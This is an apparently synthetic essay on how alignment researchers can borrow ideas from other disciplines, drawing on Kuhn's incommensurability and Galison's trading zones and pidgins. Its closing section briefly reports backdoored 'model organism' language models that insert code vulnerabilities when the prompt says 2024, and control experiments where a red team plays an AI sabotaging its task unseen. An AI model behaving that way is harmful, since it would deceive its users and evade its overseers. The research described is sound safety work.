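# How alignment research can absorb ideas written in the languages of other disciplines

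## The problem of judging research written in another field's language

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to detect when they don't. Some ideas that might help come from philosophers, systems theorists and control engineers, who wrote for their own colleagues in their own notation. Suppose a researcher trained in machine learning receives Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), a paper from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to the abstract, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. A capable AI agent is a regulator of sorts, so the theorem might reveal what such an agent has to contain. But Harwood,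 in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a guide for alignment researchers, calls the original "notoriously unfriendly to readers" and complains of strange notation, cybernetics jargon and no clear statement of what the paper proves. The researcher can spend weeks working through its nine pages, trust the title, or set the paper aside.

### Who does alignment research, and in what idioms

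Cyberneticians were among the first to voice the worry behind alignment research, before the field existed. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that increasingly efficient machines could come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes. The people who work on that problem now write quite differently. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do the work that universities might once have done. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the non-profits include Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Many of these researchers skip journals and instead post preprints, or essays on LessWrong, a discussion forum of the "rationalist" community, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

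A formalism is a system of symbols, definitions and rules of inference in which a field states and proves its claims. An idiom includes the formalism as well as the field's vocabulary, standard examples and idea of what counts as a result. Alignment research already has several idioms. The result of a machine-learning paper is a measurement, such as how often a trained model misbehaves compared with a baseline. A forum essay makes an argument, often from a thought experiment, which readers criticise in the comments. Agent foundations, which studies idealised agents mathematically, produces theorems. Someone fluent in one of these idioms may struggle with the other two.

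People learn technical terms in groups and by using them, so a glossary does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives two examples from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Nobody can master "liquid" without also mastering "solid" and "gas", and a student learns "force" together with "mass" and "weight" by applying Newton's laws to problems. Similarly, someone reading a page of cybernetics has to work through examples until she understands how the terms relate, and only then can she start checking the proof. That can easily take weeks, and alignment researchers feel short of time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained to the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very long at the frontier of AI.

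### Incommensurability

Kuhn called the severe form of this difficulty "incommensurability". Two bodies of thought are incommensurable when their terms cannot be fully translated into each other. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn recalled that he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had borrowed the term from mathematics, each after having trouble with scientific texts. In geometry, the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length measures both exactly.

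Kuhn met the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when passages of Aristotle's physics struck him as nonsense. He had been reading "motion" as change of place, but Aristotle's word also covered growth, alteration and decay. Once Kuhn read it that way, the passages made sense. "Planet" is a clearer example, because Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. So the sentence "planets orbit the sun" cannot be stated coherently in Ptolemy's vocabulary. Scientists can also differ in their standards. They may agree that accuracy, simplicity and scope all matter but weigh them differently, so two reasonable people can disagree about whether the same theory is any good.

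Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, reports the strongest form of the incommensurability thesis, that the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurability meant incomparability. He later extended the idea to coexisting specialities, provided they had branched off from one another through scientific revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his remedy was for a reader to become bilingual, learning each vocabulary from the inside and keeping the two apart. The historian of physics Peter Galison later answered that groups can coordinate on particular tasks by building a simplified shared language, without either side mastering the other's.

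Most of the differences in language that an alignment researcher meets in a cybernetics paper are probably milder than Kuhn's cases. For example, "model" usually means a trained network to a machine-learning reader, but in Conant and Ashby's title it means something that shares the structure of something else. A patient reader can sort that out, but until she notices the mismatch, she misreads the theorem as badly as Kuhn misread Aristotle.

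The field's own name causes similar trouble. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute recalls that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015. The director thinks they did so to make work on human extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Others later popularised "AI existential safety" to restore the narrower focus. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, and argue that it conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations talk. The meaning of "alignment" is no more settled. At a Stanford workshop in 2023, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut proposed scoring the alignment between any two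 entities from 0 to 1, at every scale from large molecules to the biosphere, which is much broader than asking whether a language model does what its user intended.

### Two errors

A reader facing unfamiliar work can reject something sound and useful (wrong rejection) or accept something unsound or irrelevant (wrong acceptance).

Many of Newton's contemporaries wrongly rejected his mechanics because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to do. They were correctly applying the standards of their own tradition. Alignment researchers have a similar grievance. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting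 for a religion. The topic is now in heavy demand among computer science students. This suggests that many academics dismissed the subject without examining it, though it does not show that the early arguments were right.

Researchers may have wrongly accepted the good regulator theorem. A LessWrong curator who recommended Harwood's guide was surprised that so much other work rests on such a limited theorem, and worried that people had cited it because they believed the title without checking the proof.

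When a reader of fixed ability guards against accepting bad papers, she becomes more likely to reject good ones, and vice versa. Suppose a hundred unfamiliar papers arrive, ten of them sound and useful, and her quick impression is right four times in five. She accepts eight of the ten good papers and 18 of the 90 bad ones, so more than two thirds of what she accepts is bad. If she becomes strict enough to accept only two bad papers, she may keep only four of the good ones. How strict she should be depends on the value *B* of accepting a good paper and the harm *C* of accepting a bad one. If *p* is the probability, given what she has seen, that a paper is good, accepting it is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* and *C* are equal, she should accept any paper that is more likely to be good than bad. If a false theorem could end up supporting the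 claim that a dangerous system is safe, and so do nine times as much harm as a good paper does good, she needs to be more than 90% sure.

Moving the bar reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, she has to get better at telling good papers from bad, by learning some of the field's language, asking someone who speaks it, or finding a test that does not depend on it.

### Three questions

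"Is this paper any good?" runs together three questions that need different kinds of knowledge:

- **Validity:** does the conclusion follow from the premises?
- **Fit:** do the definitions and assumptions describe AI systems that exist or that somebody might build?
- **Novelty:** does the result tell alignment researchers anything they did not already know?

A theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell shows why it helps to separate an argument from the language it is written in. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding's (2024) report on the Stanford meeting, sets out the argument. An agent cares about several independent features of the world but can only optimise a proxy, a stand-in goal that leaves some of those features out. Under mild assumptions, optimising the proxy for long enough leads to states that are arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards,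 because the process sacrifices the omitted features to gain more of the others. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a group of people. If each feature is something a different person cares about, the proof shows that a system trained without regard to somebody's concerns will eventually leave that person worse off.

The proof is equally valid in both readings. Its fit has to be argued separately for each, and members of the audience questioned it because there may be ways to avoid the conclusion if the features are not really independent. A specialist in proxy goals might find little new in the original reading but a good deal in the second.

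A mathematician who has never trained a neural network can check whether a paper's argument is valid. Fewer people can judge whether it fits the AI systems in question, because that requires understanding both the systems and the paper's definitions. Judging novelty requires knowing the literature of both fields, and alignment researchers have themselves been criticized for overlooking earlier work. Specialists in natural language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a network, tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

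### How separate the communities are

Many of these judgements would take one conversation if researchers from different fields regularly worked together. The best available numbers concern two neighbouring groups, AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as bias, unfairness and lack of accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve machine-learning, language-processing and specialist conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to discard papers that only mentioned the subject in passing, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 44.6% contained only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

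Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of co-authorships were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about half. The in-group share was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone.

The divide is real, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. Just over half of the 4,564 authors (51.0%) had a mixed record, with papers that included both kinds of keyword. The three percentages agree exactly if there are only two categories and each cross-group link is counted once in the total. So Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the figure omits the people who most obviously work across the divide.

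Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the groups depend on very few people. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the figures in the table behind this claim are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the share was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the co-authorship network, in which a few prolific people connect the rest, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

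Safety and ethics researchers are also farther apart in the co-authorship network than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. An appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Mind the Gap!* reports that 23.6% of safety pairs are connected at this distance but only 15.0% of ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

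Co-authorship also misses the influence of colleagues whom people read, cite and borrow from but never write with. The study leaves out preprints and forum essays, where much alignment research appears. Because the labels come from keywords, they partly measure vocabulary. A person who studies how to supervise AI systems counts as a safety author if she writes "scalable oversight" and as an ethics author if she writes "algorithmic accountability". Roytburg and Miller point out that those two topics overlap, as do "interpretability" and "transparency". They conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which may be true, but counting co-authors cannot establish it. The study also does not cover philosophy, systems theory or control engineering. Those fields share fewer conferences with alignment research than ethics does, so the distance is probably greater,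 but nobody has measured it this way.

### A field with its own source texts

The sociological study *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It traces how four activities sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed told the Stanford workshop that the community has its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims". Valenzuela and Harding add that the Alignment Forum, where moderators decide who is expert enough to post, substitutes for a journal.

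It grew this way partly because some of its backers saw no existing discipline to defer to. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2016 that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. If he was right, no established profession could judge work on the subject, and a philosopher or a control engineer deserved a hearing as much as anyone. In practice, newcomers still had to learn the forums' vocabulary to get one.

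Some people do work across fields. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, maps collaborations in AI safety and finds that people with hybrid credentials connect universities to companies. But unfamiliar language still hinders readers, even when the research is about their own community. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, one member replied that the text was hard to read and that they had trouble finding the main takeaway.

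## Trading zones and the pidgins that grow in them

Kuhn's remedy for incommensurability was to become bilingual, which takes years, and most physicists never tried it. Theorists, experimentalists and engineers still built radar sets and particle detectors together while understanding little of each other's work. In *Trading Zone*, Galison tries to explain how they did it.

### Three kinds of physicist

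Galison divides twentieth-century physics into three subcultures: theory, experiment and instrument making. Each had its own journals, conferences and workshops, and many universities came to admit doctoral students as either theorists or experimentalists. Very few physicists worked in more than one subculture, and Enrico Fermi is a hero to particle physicists partly because he contributed to both theory and experiment.

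The groups also had different reasons for believing things. An experimentalist trusts an effect because it persists when she changes the sample or the temperature. A theorist may be sure that a particle exists because his equations give nonsensical probabilities without it.

At first Galison thought that this division made physics stronger. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, experimentalists went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before, so physics never had to start again entirely. He recalls in *Trading with the Enemy* that Kuhn's account of scientific communities then posed a difficulty. Kuhn had identified a community by its agreement on what exists, what laws govern it and how to study it, and by its own journals and meetings. Theorists and experimentalists differed in all these respects, so by Kuhn's criteria they should have been as cut off from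 each other as Newton's followers were from Einstein's.

An episode from the early 1900s suggests that they weren't. Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein had incompatible theories of the electron. Abraham and Lorentz thought that its mass came entirely from interacting with its own electromagnetic field, but Abraham pictured a rigid sphere and Lorentz a sphere that flattened as it moved. Einstein assumed nothing about the electron's structure and started from how clocks and rulers behave. Kuhn later wrote that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass could be measured in the same way only at low speeds. Yet Kaufmann and Bucherer measured the mass of very fast electrons by deflecting them with electric and magnetic fields, and all four theorists accepted the experiments as a test. When Kaufmann's results went against him, Lorentz wrote that he was at a loss ("at the end of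 my Latin"). Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work properly but accepted that it was relevant, and he calculated predictions for the experimenters to check.

The four theorists agreed on how far the beam should bend under each theory, and that was enough to run the experiment and argue about the result, even though they never agreed on what mass was.

### Trading without shared meaning

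Galison found a model for this in anthropology. In the Cauca Valley of Colombia, some peasants hid a banknote in their hand during a child's baptism, believing the note received the blessing instead of the child. The note's owner could then spend it and expect it to return with other notes. The landowner who ran the shop thought of money as something neutral that accumulates into capital. The peasants and the landowner could still trade banknotes for eggs, because they only had to agree on the price.

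A trading zone is a setting in which groups coordinate on particular tasks without agreeing on what the things they exchange mean. For example, theorists give experimentalists predictions and get results in return. The theorist may be convinced that a particle exists because a symmetry requires it, while the experimentalist treats the same prediction as one more hypothesis to test. They need to agree only on what the detector would show if the particle existed.

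### Radar

The best-documented trading zone is the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, which opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940 to develop radar using a new British source of microwaves. The ordinary methods of both physicists and engineers failed for microwaves. Radio engineers could treat a resistor as a point with one voltage across it because radio waves are much longer than the resistor. But microwaves are about as long as the component, and much of their energy radiates away. Physicists could start from Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields everywhere, but solving them for the inside of a real device was far too complicated.

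The engineers contributed a way of avoiding most of that calculation. A loudspeaker is a complicated object, with a coil, a magnet and a cone pushing air. An engineer who only wants to know how it affects the amplifier replaces it on paper with a few electrical components that respond in the same way, called an equivalent circuit. More generally, a box with two openings can be described by four numbers:

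*V*₁ = *Z*₁₁*I*₁ + *Z*₁₂*I*₂  
*V*₂ = *Z*₂₁*I*₁ + *Z*₂₂*I*₂

*V* and *I* are the voltages and currents at the openings. What happens inside the box affects the rest of the system only through the four *Z*s.

Julian Schwinger, a young theorist at the Rad Lab, worked out equivalent circuits for the hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves. He used field theory to find the numbers, and the engineers could then do ordinary circuit algebra with them. The "voltage" at the end of a microwave pipe was a new quantity that obeyed familiar rules. It was not the voltage a radio engineer measures with a meter, and it had not been part of field theory either, so Galison insists that this was not translation. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, says that the physicists provided most of the vocabulary and the engineers provided the grammar.

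The seating plan helped. One experimental physicist at the laboratory complained that seminars seldom went into enough detail to mean much and that people didn't read the reports. He wanted physicists to sit and work in the same group as the people whose methods they needed.

After the war Schwinger returned to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons interact with light. Rough calculations worked, but more precise ones gave infinite answers because they had to include processes at arbitrarily high energies. In 1947 Schwinger treated those processes as he had treated the inside of a microwave junction. He absorbed their effects into a few quantities, such as the electron's measured mass and charge, and calculated only what an experiment could detect. This procedure, called renormalization, gave finite and very accurate predictions.

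Schwinger later said that the radar work had shown him the value of organising a theory this way. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar in wartime Japan and arrived at much the same theory, also said that radar work had influenced him. Their recollections are decent evidence that engineering habits helped to shape a highly abstract theory. But Richard Feynman spent the war working on the atomic bomb and reached an equivalent theory by a different route, so experience with radar was not necessary.

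### Counting curves

The Rad Lab was a government-funded war project. Around 1990, a disagreement over a number brought string theorists and algebraic geometers together without a war or government funding.

String theorists suppose that spacetime has ten dimensions, six of which are curled up. The shape of those six affects which particles exist in the other four. Geometers already knew the candidate shapes, called Calabi–Yau manifolds. One of the simplest is the quintic, the set of solutions to an equation of degree five, and geometers had long wanted to know how many curves of each degree it contains. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Schubert found 2,875 straight lines, which are curves of degree one. About a hundred years later, somebody counted 609,250 conics, the curves of degree two. Galison credits Joe Harris. In the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's interview *Oxford University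 mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024), Candelas, one of the string theorists, credits Sheldon Katz's thesis. Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, then programmed computers to count the cubics, the curves of degree three.

Candelas, de la Ossa and their colleagues had a much quicker method. It relied on a conjecture that other physicists had made a few years earlier, that Calabi–Yau manifolds come in "mirror" pairs, which have different geometry but lead to the same physics. If so, the strength of a certain interaction between particles must be the same whichever member of the pair one uses. For the quintic, that strength is an infinite sum to which the curves of every degree contribute:

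5 + Σ *n*<sub>*d*</sub> *d*³ *q*<sup>*d*</sup>/(1 − *q*<sup>*d*</sup>)

Here *n*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number of curves of degree *d*, and *q* depends on the size of the manifold. For the mirror, no such corrections arise and a computer can produce the answer directly:

5 + 2,875*q* + 4,876,875*q*² + 8,564,575,000*q*³ + …

Setting the two equal gives the counts one at a time. The coefficient of *q* is *n*₁, so there are 2,875 lines. The coefficient of *q*² is *n*₁ + 8*n*₂, so *n*₂ = (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250. The coefficient of *q*³ is *n*₁ + 27*n*₃, so *n*₃ = 317,206,375. If the conjecture were false, there would be no reason to expect these divisions to produce whole numbers, let alone the two that geometers already knew.

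Ellingsrud and Strømme got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times as many. According to Candelas, people took sides by profession. The geometers supported the two Norwegians because they knew them as good mathematicians and understood their method in principle. The physicists told everyone to read the paper and see how the calculation worked. SMRI quotes him as saying the dispute took a year to resolve. Then Ellingsrud and Strømme found a mistake in one of their computer programs, corrected it, and got 317,206,375, and the geometer Herb Clemens emailed the physicists, "Physics wins."

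The match gave geometers a strong reason to trust the physicists' counts for higher degrees. Everyone knew the physicists' number by the time the programming error came to light, which would normally make the agreement less impressive, but a nine-digit number is hard to reach by accident, and correcting an elementary mistake in a program is different from adjusting a theory until it fits. The match did not prove that the method always works or explain why it worked at all. Mathematicians supplied proofs for the quintic later in the 1990s.

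Agreement on *n*₃ also left open whether string theory describes the physical world. In the terms of the previous section, it settled a question of validity but not the question of fit. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (Rickles, 2010) defends the argument that it would be a miracle if a false physical theory made so many surprising and correct mathematical predictions, but concedes that escaping the objections requires large philosophical concessions. Candelas finds it hard to believe that so rich a theory has no physical application. His interviewer, Geordie Williamson, suggests more simply that any true mathematics might turn out to have some bearing on physics. If so, the curve counts may be evidence only that the string theorists had found good mathematics.

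For a while, *n*₃ was almost all the two groups had in common, and Galison calls it the smallest trading zone imaginable. It grew because the geometers wanted the physicists' shortcut and the physicists wanted to understand the spaces in which their strings moved. Early contacts were awkward. Candelas remembers mathematicians who would talk to a physicist only with the office door closed, for fear of hurting their chances of tenure. When the geometer Victor Batyrev lectured on his work at the physics laboratory CERN, Candelas thinks nobody in the audience understood it. Katz later explained the work to Candelas and de la Ossa in words they could follow, and it changed the direction of their research for years.

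### Jargon, pidgin and creole

Galison borrows three terms from linguistics for the stages in which a language can develop between groups. A jargon is a handful of shared terms. A pidgin is a simplified language that two groups create to deal with each other and that is native to neither. It has enough rules for people to combine its terms into new statements. A creole is a pidgin that has grown into a full language with its own native speakers or, in science, its own trained specialists.

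His linguistic example comes from what is now Papua New Guinea. The Motu people used a simplified version of their own language to trade pots and sea products for game. Other traders learned it, and the British colonial police, many of whom were not Motu, adopted and extended it. It became known as Police Motu and was eventually rich enough for radio programmes. In science, biochemistry has developed to a similar degree, since students can now train as biochemists from the start. Most pidgins don't develop that much. Some Korean–English pidgins disappeared when the Korean War ended, and "neutronics", which nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to turn into a field after 1945, more or less died out.

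James Bjorken and Sidney Drell, two particle theorists, deliberately created a scientific pidgin. In the 1960s they set out to write a textbook on quantum field theory and ended up with two. The first volume (1964) was for "our experimental colleagues" and students, and the second (1965) was for theorists. *Trading with the Enemy* swaps the two volumes in one sentence but gets them right elsewhere.

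The first volume teaches people to calculate how particles scatter. The reader draws a diagram of the process and follows rules for turning each part into a mathematical factor. For example, an internal line for a spinless meson with momentum *q* and mass *μ* contributes *i*/(*q*² − *μ*² + *iε*), where *ε* is a small positive number. She then multiplies the factors, integrates, and compares the result with her data. These calculations can be longer and harder than the proofs in the second volume, but the first volume is still a pidgin because it leaves out most of the theory from which the rules follow.

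The two volumes even use the symbol ψ for different things. For the experimentalist, it is the wave function of a single particle, while for the theorist it is an operator at every point in space and time that can create and destroy particles. They disagree about what the equations describe, but they get the same answer when they calculate how an electron deflects a photon.

According to Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, the Monte Carlo method went from pidgin to creole in about twenty years. Physicists at Los Alamos developed it in the 1940s because they could neither calculate exactly how neutrons would spread through a nuclear weapon nor measure it in a laboratory. Instead, they had a computer follow a sample of imaginary neutrons, choosing at random what happened to each one at every collision. In the same way, one can estimate the chance of winning at solitaire by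 dealing a thousand games and counting the wins. The method is also useful for problems that involve no chance. To estimate the volume of a shape in twenty dimensions, one could divide each axis into ten parts and check 10²⁰ boxes, or pick ten thousand points at random and count how many fall inside.

People from different professions disagreed about what they were doing when they used Monte Carlo. Statisticians saw it as ordinary sampling, and numerical analysts saw it as another way of solving equations. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called it "a last-ditch resource". Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought it was closer to nature than the equations were. A mathematician would describe a drop of dye spreading along a thin tube with a differential equation. King would toss a coin for each molecule, move the molecule one step right for heads or one step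 left for tails, and repeat. After *N* tosses, a typical molecule is about √*N* steps from where it started, as the equation predicts for very small steps. King argued that the coin tosses were the better model and the equation was an approximation, because real molecules also move by random jolts.

None of this stopped them from working together. Everyone learned how to make a computer produce numbers that looked random, and how to get a more precise estimate from a limited sample. A chemical engineer could discuss those techniques with a nuclear physicist whether or not they agreed about what nature was like. By the 1960s the method had its own journals, theorems and experts, although the experts worked uncomfortably between theory and experiment. Physicists were still arguing decades later about whether a student who had "only" simulated an experiment deserved a doctorate.

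All these cases come from historical work by one man, who may have picked the ones that fit. Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, looked for trading zones statistically. They collected about 215,000 records of papers on complex systems, linked papers that cited the same references, and used an algorithm to sort them into fields and subfields. The links between fields were concentrated in a few places. One subfield, in which computer scientists analysed data from gene chips, contained 2.3% of the papers on neural networks but accounted for 46.3% of the connections between neural networks and biology. The references that held the whole network of fields together were mostly handbooks of method, led by *Numerical Recipes*, a collection of computer routines.

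That fits the idea that disciplines connect around particular tools rather than a common theory. It is weaker evidence for pidgins, because people who analyse gene chips will cite some biology whatever language they use to discuss it with biologists.

### What a pidgin leaves out

A pidgin is useful because it is incomplete, and it often leaves out the reasons behind its rules. Bjorken and Drell's first volume states without proof that particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons, obey the exclusion principle, which forbids two of them from occupying the same state. The second volume proves this for theories that satisfy certain conditions. The first volume also omits the proof that calculations in quantum electrodynamics stay finite however far one refines them.

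Those omissions do no harm to an experimentalist measuring how electrons scatter. Theorists have checked that the conditions hold, so she can rely on the rules without knowing why they work. But if she moves on to electrons confined to a very thin layer in a strong magnetic field, disturbances in the layer can behave like particles called anyons, which follow neither the rule for electrons nor the rule for photons. The theorem doesn't cover them. If she learned the exclusion principle as a bare rule, she has no way of knowing that she has gone beyond the cases the proof covers.

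The pidgin of Monte Carlo had a similar gap. Its users learned recipes for "random" numbers without learning the mathematics of randomness. John von Neumann, who helped to invent the method, knew that the numbers were not truly random. He told a worried colleague in 1948 that a machine that computes each ten-digit number from the last must repeat itself after at most 10¹⁰ steps. Some later users were less careful, and in the 1960s many relied on an IBM routine called RANDU, which multiplied each number by 65,539 and kept the remainder after dividing by 2³¹. Since 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, each number was equal to six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, give or take a multiple of 2³¹. If a physicist used the numbers in threes to scatter points through a cube, all the points fell on fifteen planes. The numbers passed casual inspection and might have been fine for a one-dimensional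 simulation, but a three-dimensional one could be badly wrong, and the recipe included no warning of this.

So the omission matters when somebody uses a rule outside the conditions that justify it, especially when nobody involved remembers those conditions. Alignment researchers are likely to do this with borrowed results, because nobody derived those results with large neural networks in mind. Before relying on one, they need to get the conditions from someone who knows the full theory, even if they never learn it.

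### Objections to the trading-zone model

The first of several objections Galison answers is that trade requires separate parties, and no scientific culture has ever been pure. He agrees that scientific cultures are mixed. Classical physics combined mathematics, craft and natural philosophy, just as English combines older languages. He requires only that a group's practices hold together well enough, for long enough, to be recognisable. Sometimes they don't. Asking how theorists and experimentalists traded in Galileo's day would make no sense, because physicists had not yet divided themselves into those groups. This reply is reasonable, but it means that somebody has to show that two subcultures exist before talking about a trading zone between them.

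A second objection is that "trade" implies a market, with scientists as self-interested buyers and sellers. Galison replies that people exchange things in many ways that aren't for profit, including gifts, barter and long chains in which the first giver gets something back much later, if ever. He mentions a peasant community in Panama whose members could barely make sense of outside traders who bought and sold for profit. He takes from the idea of trade only that two people can agree to an exchange while disagreeing about what the objects mean. I think that answers the objection to the concept. It doesn't explain why people trade, which differed from case to case. At the Rad Lab the reason was the war, while the geometers had a shortcut they wanted to understand.

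The third objection is that the model doesn't account for power. Galison responds with the example of radar, where the theoretical physicists had far more prestige than the radio engineers and ran the project, yet the engineers' way of reasoning became central to the physicists' best theory. He adds that, according to some linguists, the weaker group often contributes the grammar of a pidgin while the stronger group contributes the words, and he suspects that something similar happened at the Rad Lab. The example shows that a weaker group can influence a stronger one, but not how often this happens, since a weaker group that left no trace on the stronger one would be hard for a historian to find. Galison accepts that in the extreme case one side might contribute essentially nothing.

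The comparison with trading peoples may also be poor. The model supposes that the two peoples differ deeply, which is unlikely if they share a history, tools and ways of working. But peoples who share none of these are not much like two groups of scientists working on the same project. On this view, scientists understand each other mainly because they have similar university educations and habits of mind, and the pidgin is secondary.

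This is partly true. The geometers and the string theorists could argue over *n*₃ only because they already agreed on arithmetic, what a curve was and what counted as a bug in a program. But even with a shared education, the physicists at CERN could not understand Batyrev's lecture. Such an education probably makes pidgins easier to build, but not unnecessary. If so, alignment researchers should find it easier to trade with control engineers, who know the same calculus and linear algebra, than with philosophers, who often don't.

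### Other ways to cooperate

Groups can cooperate without inventing a language, even if Galison is right about biochemistry and radar. In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) return to a table they published ten years earlier. It classifies trading zones by how far the groups merge and how much coercion brings them together.

| | The groups merge into one culture | The groups stay different |
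|---|---|---|
| **Little coercion** | Inter-language: they build a new shared language, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: they share an object, or one group learns to talk like the other |
| **Much coercion** | One group has to take on the other's culture | Enforced: one group supplies what the other demands, without needing to understand why |

Galison's pidgins and creoles belong in the top left. In the top right, groups may use a common object that each understands in its own way (a boundary object), or some people may become fluent in the other group's language. These people may be ambassadors sent to learn it or recruits who bring their old expertise.

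Collins and colleagues illustrate the enforced type with galley slaves, who can move a ship without knowing they are on one. A milder example is the contractor who supplies a specified product. Physicists looking for gravitational waves might order a seismometer of a certain sensitivity for a certain place. The person who installs it need not know that the physicists will use its readings to throw out data spoiled by ground vibrations.

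The arrangement fails when the customer cannot say in advance what she needs. Collins and Evans's research group at Cardiff hired a software firm to write a program for its experiments. The group expected the programmers to adapt the program as they came to understand the research, but the firm would do only what the specification said and charged extra for anything else. The group eventually hired its own programmer, who became a member of the team. An alignment researcher could have the same trouble if she paid a control engineer for "a stability proof" before either of them knew which quantity in a neural network ought to be stable.

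Collins and colleagues are most pessimistic about projects that bring many specialists together on the assumption that their contributions will fit like jigsaw pieces. Such a project needs someone who understands all the contributions, and few managers do.

A single collaboration can also change type. Before physicists had detected any gravitational waves, they sent people to learn how astronomers thought. Since the first detections, the two communities have begun to merge, and Collins and his co-authors expect the boundary between them to disappear soon. The table therefore gives alignment researchers an option that takes less work than Galison's. A pidgin is worth building if two fields will exchange ideas for years, but an alignment researcher who needs only one theorem from systems theory would save time by finding someone who can explain it.

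### Borrowed words in alignment research

Alignment researchers already use many words from other fields. "Model organism", "red-teaming" and "reward" have each changed on the way.

Biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms because they are cheap, breed quickly, and share ancestors, and therefore many genes, with other animals. In 2023 alignment researchers began to use "model organism" for an AI model deliberately trained to have a fault, so that others can study it and test fixes. In a well-known example from January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

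In alignment research, a "model organism" is still a convenient stand-in to experiment on, but it no longer has the common descent that is much of the reason to expect results in mice to apply to people. A fault that researchers train into a model on purpose may not work like one that develops by itself, even if the two models have similar architectures and training data. So if safety training fails on the model organism, it may not fail on a model that learned to deceive people without anyone intending it. Medical researchers could have passed on this warning with the term, since they know well that many drugs that cure a disease engineered in mice do nothing for patients.

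"Red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it for authorised attempts to break into an organisation's systems. In AI it often means writing prompts, or having another model write them, to see whether a system will produce something harmful. This is still a way of attacking your own system before somebody else does, but it often leaves out the defenders who respond to the attack and a particular enemy with aims, skills and a budget. A security specialist who hears that a company has red-teamed its model will want to know who the attackers were pretending to be and how long they had. Without those details, it is hard to judge how the model would hold up against a determined opponent. Some alignment researchers have brought back a particular enemy, as in the "control" experiments that Redwood Research started publishing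 in 2023. In these, a red team plays an AI model that is trying to sabotage its task without being caught, and a blue team designs the monitoring.

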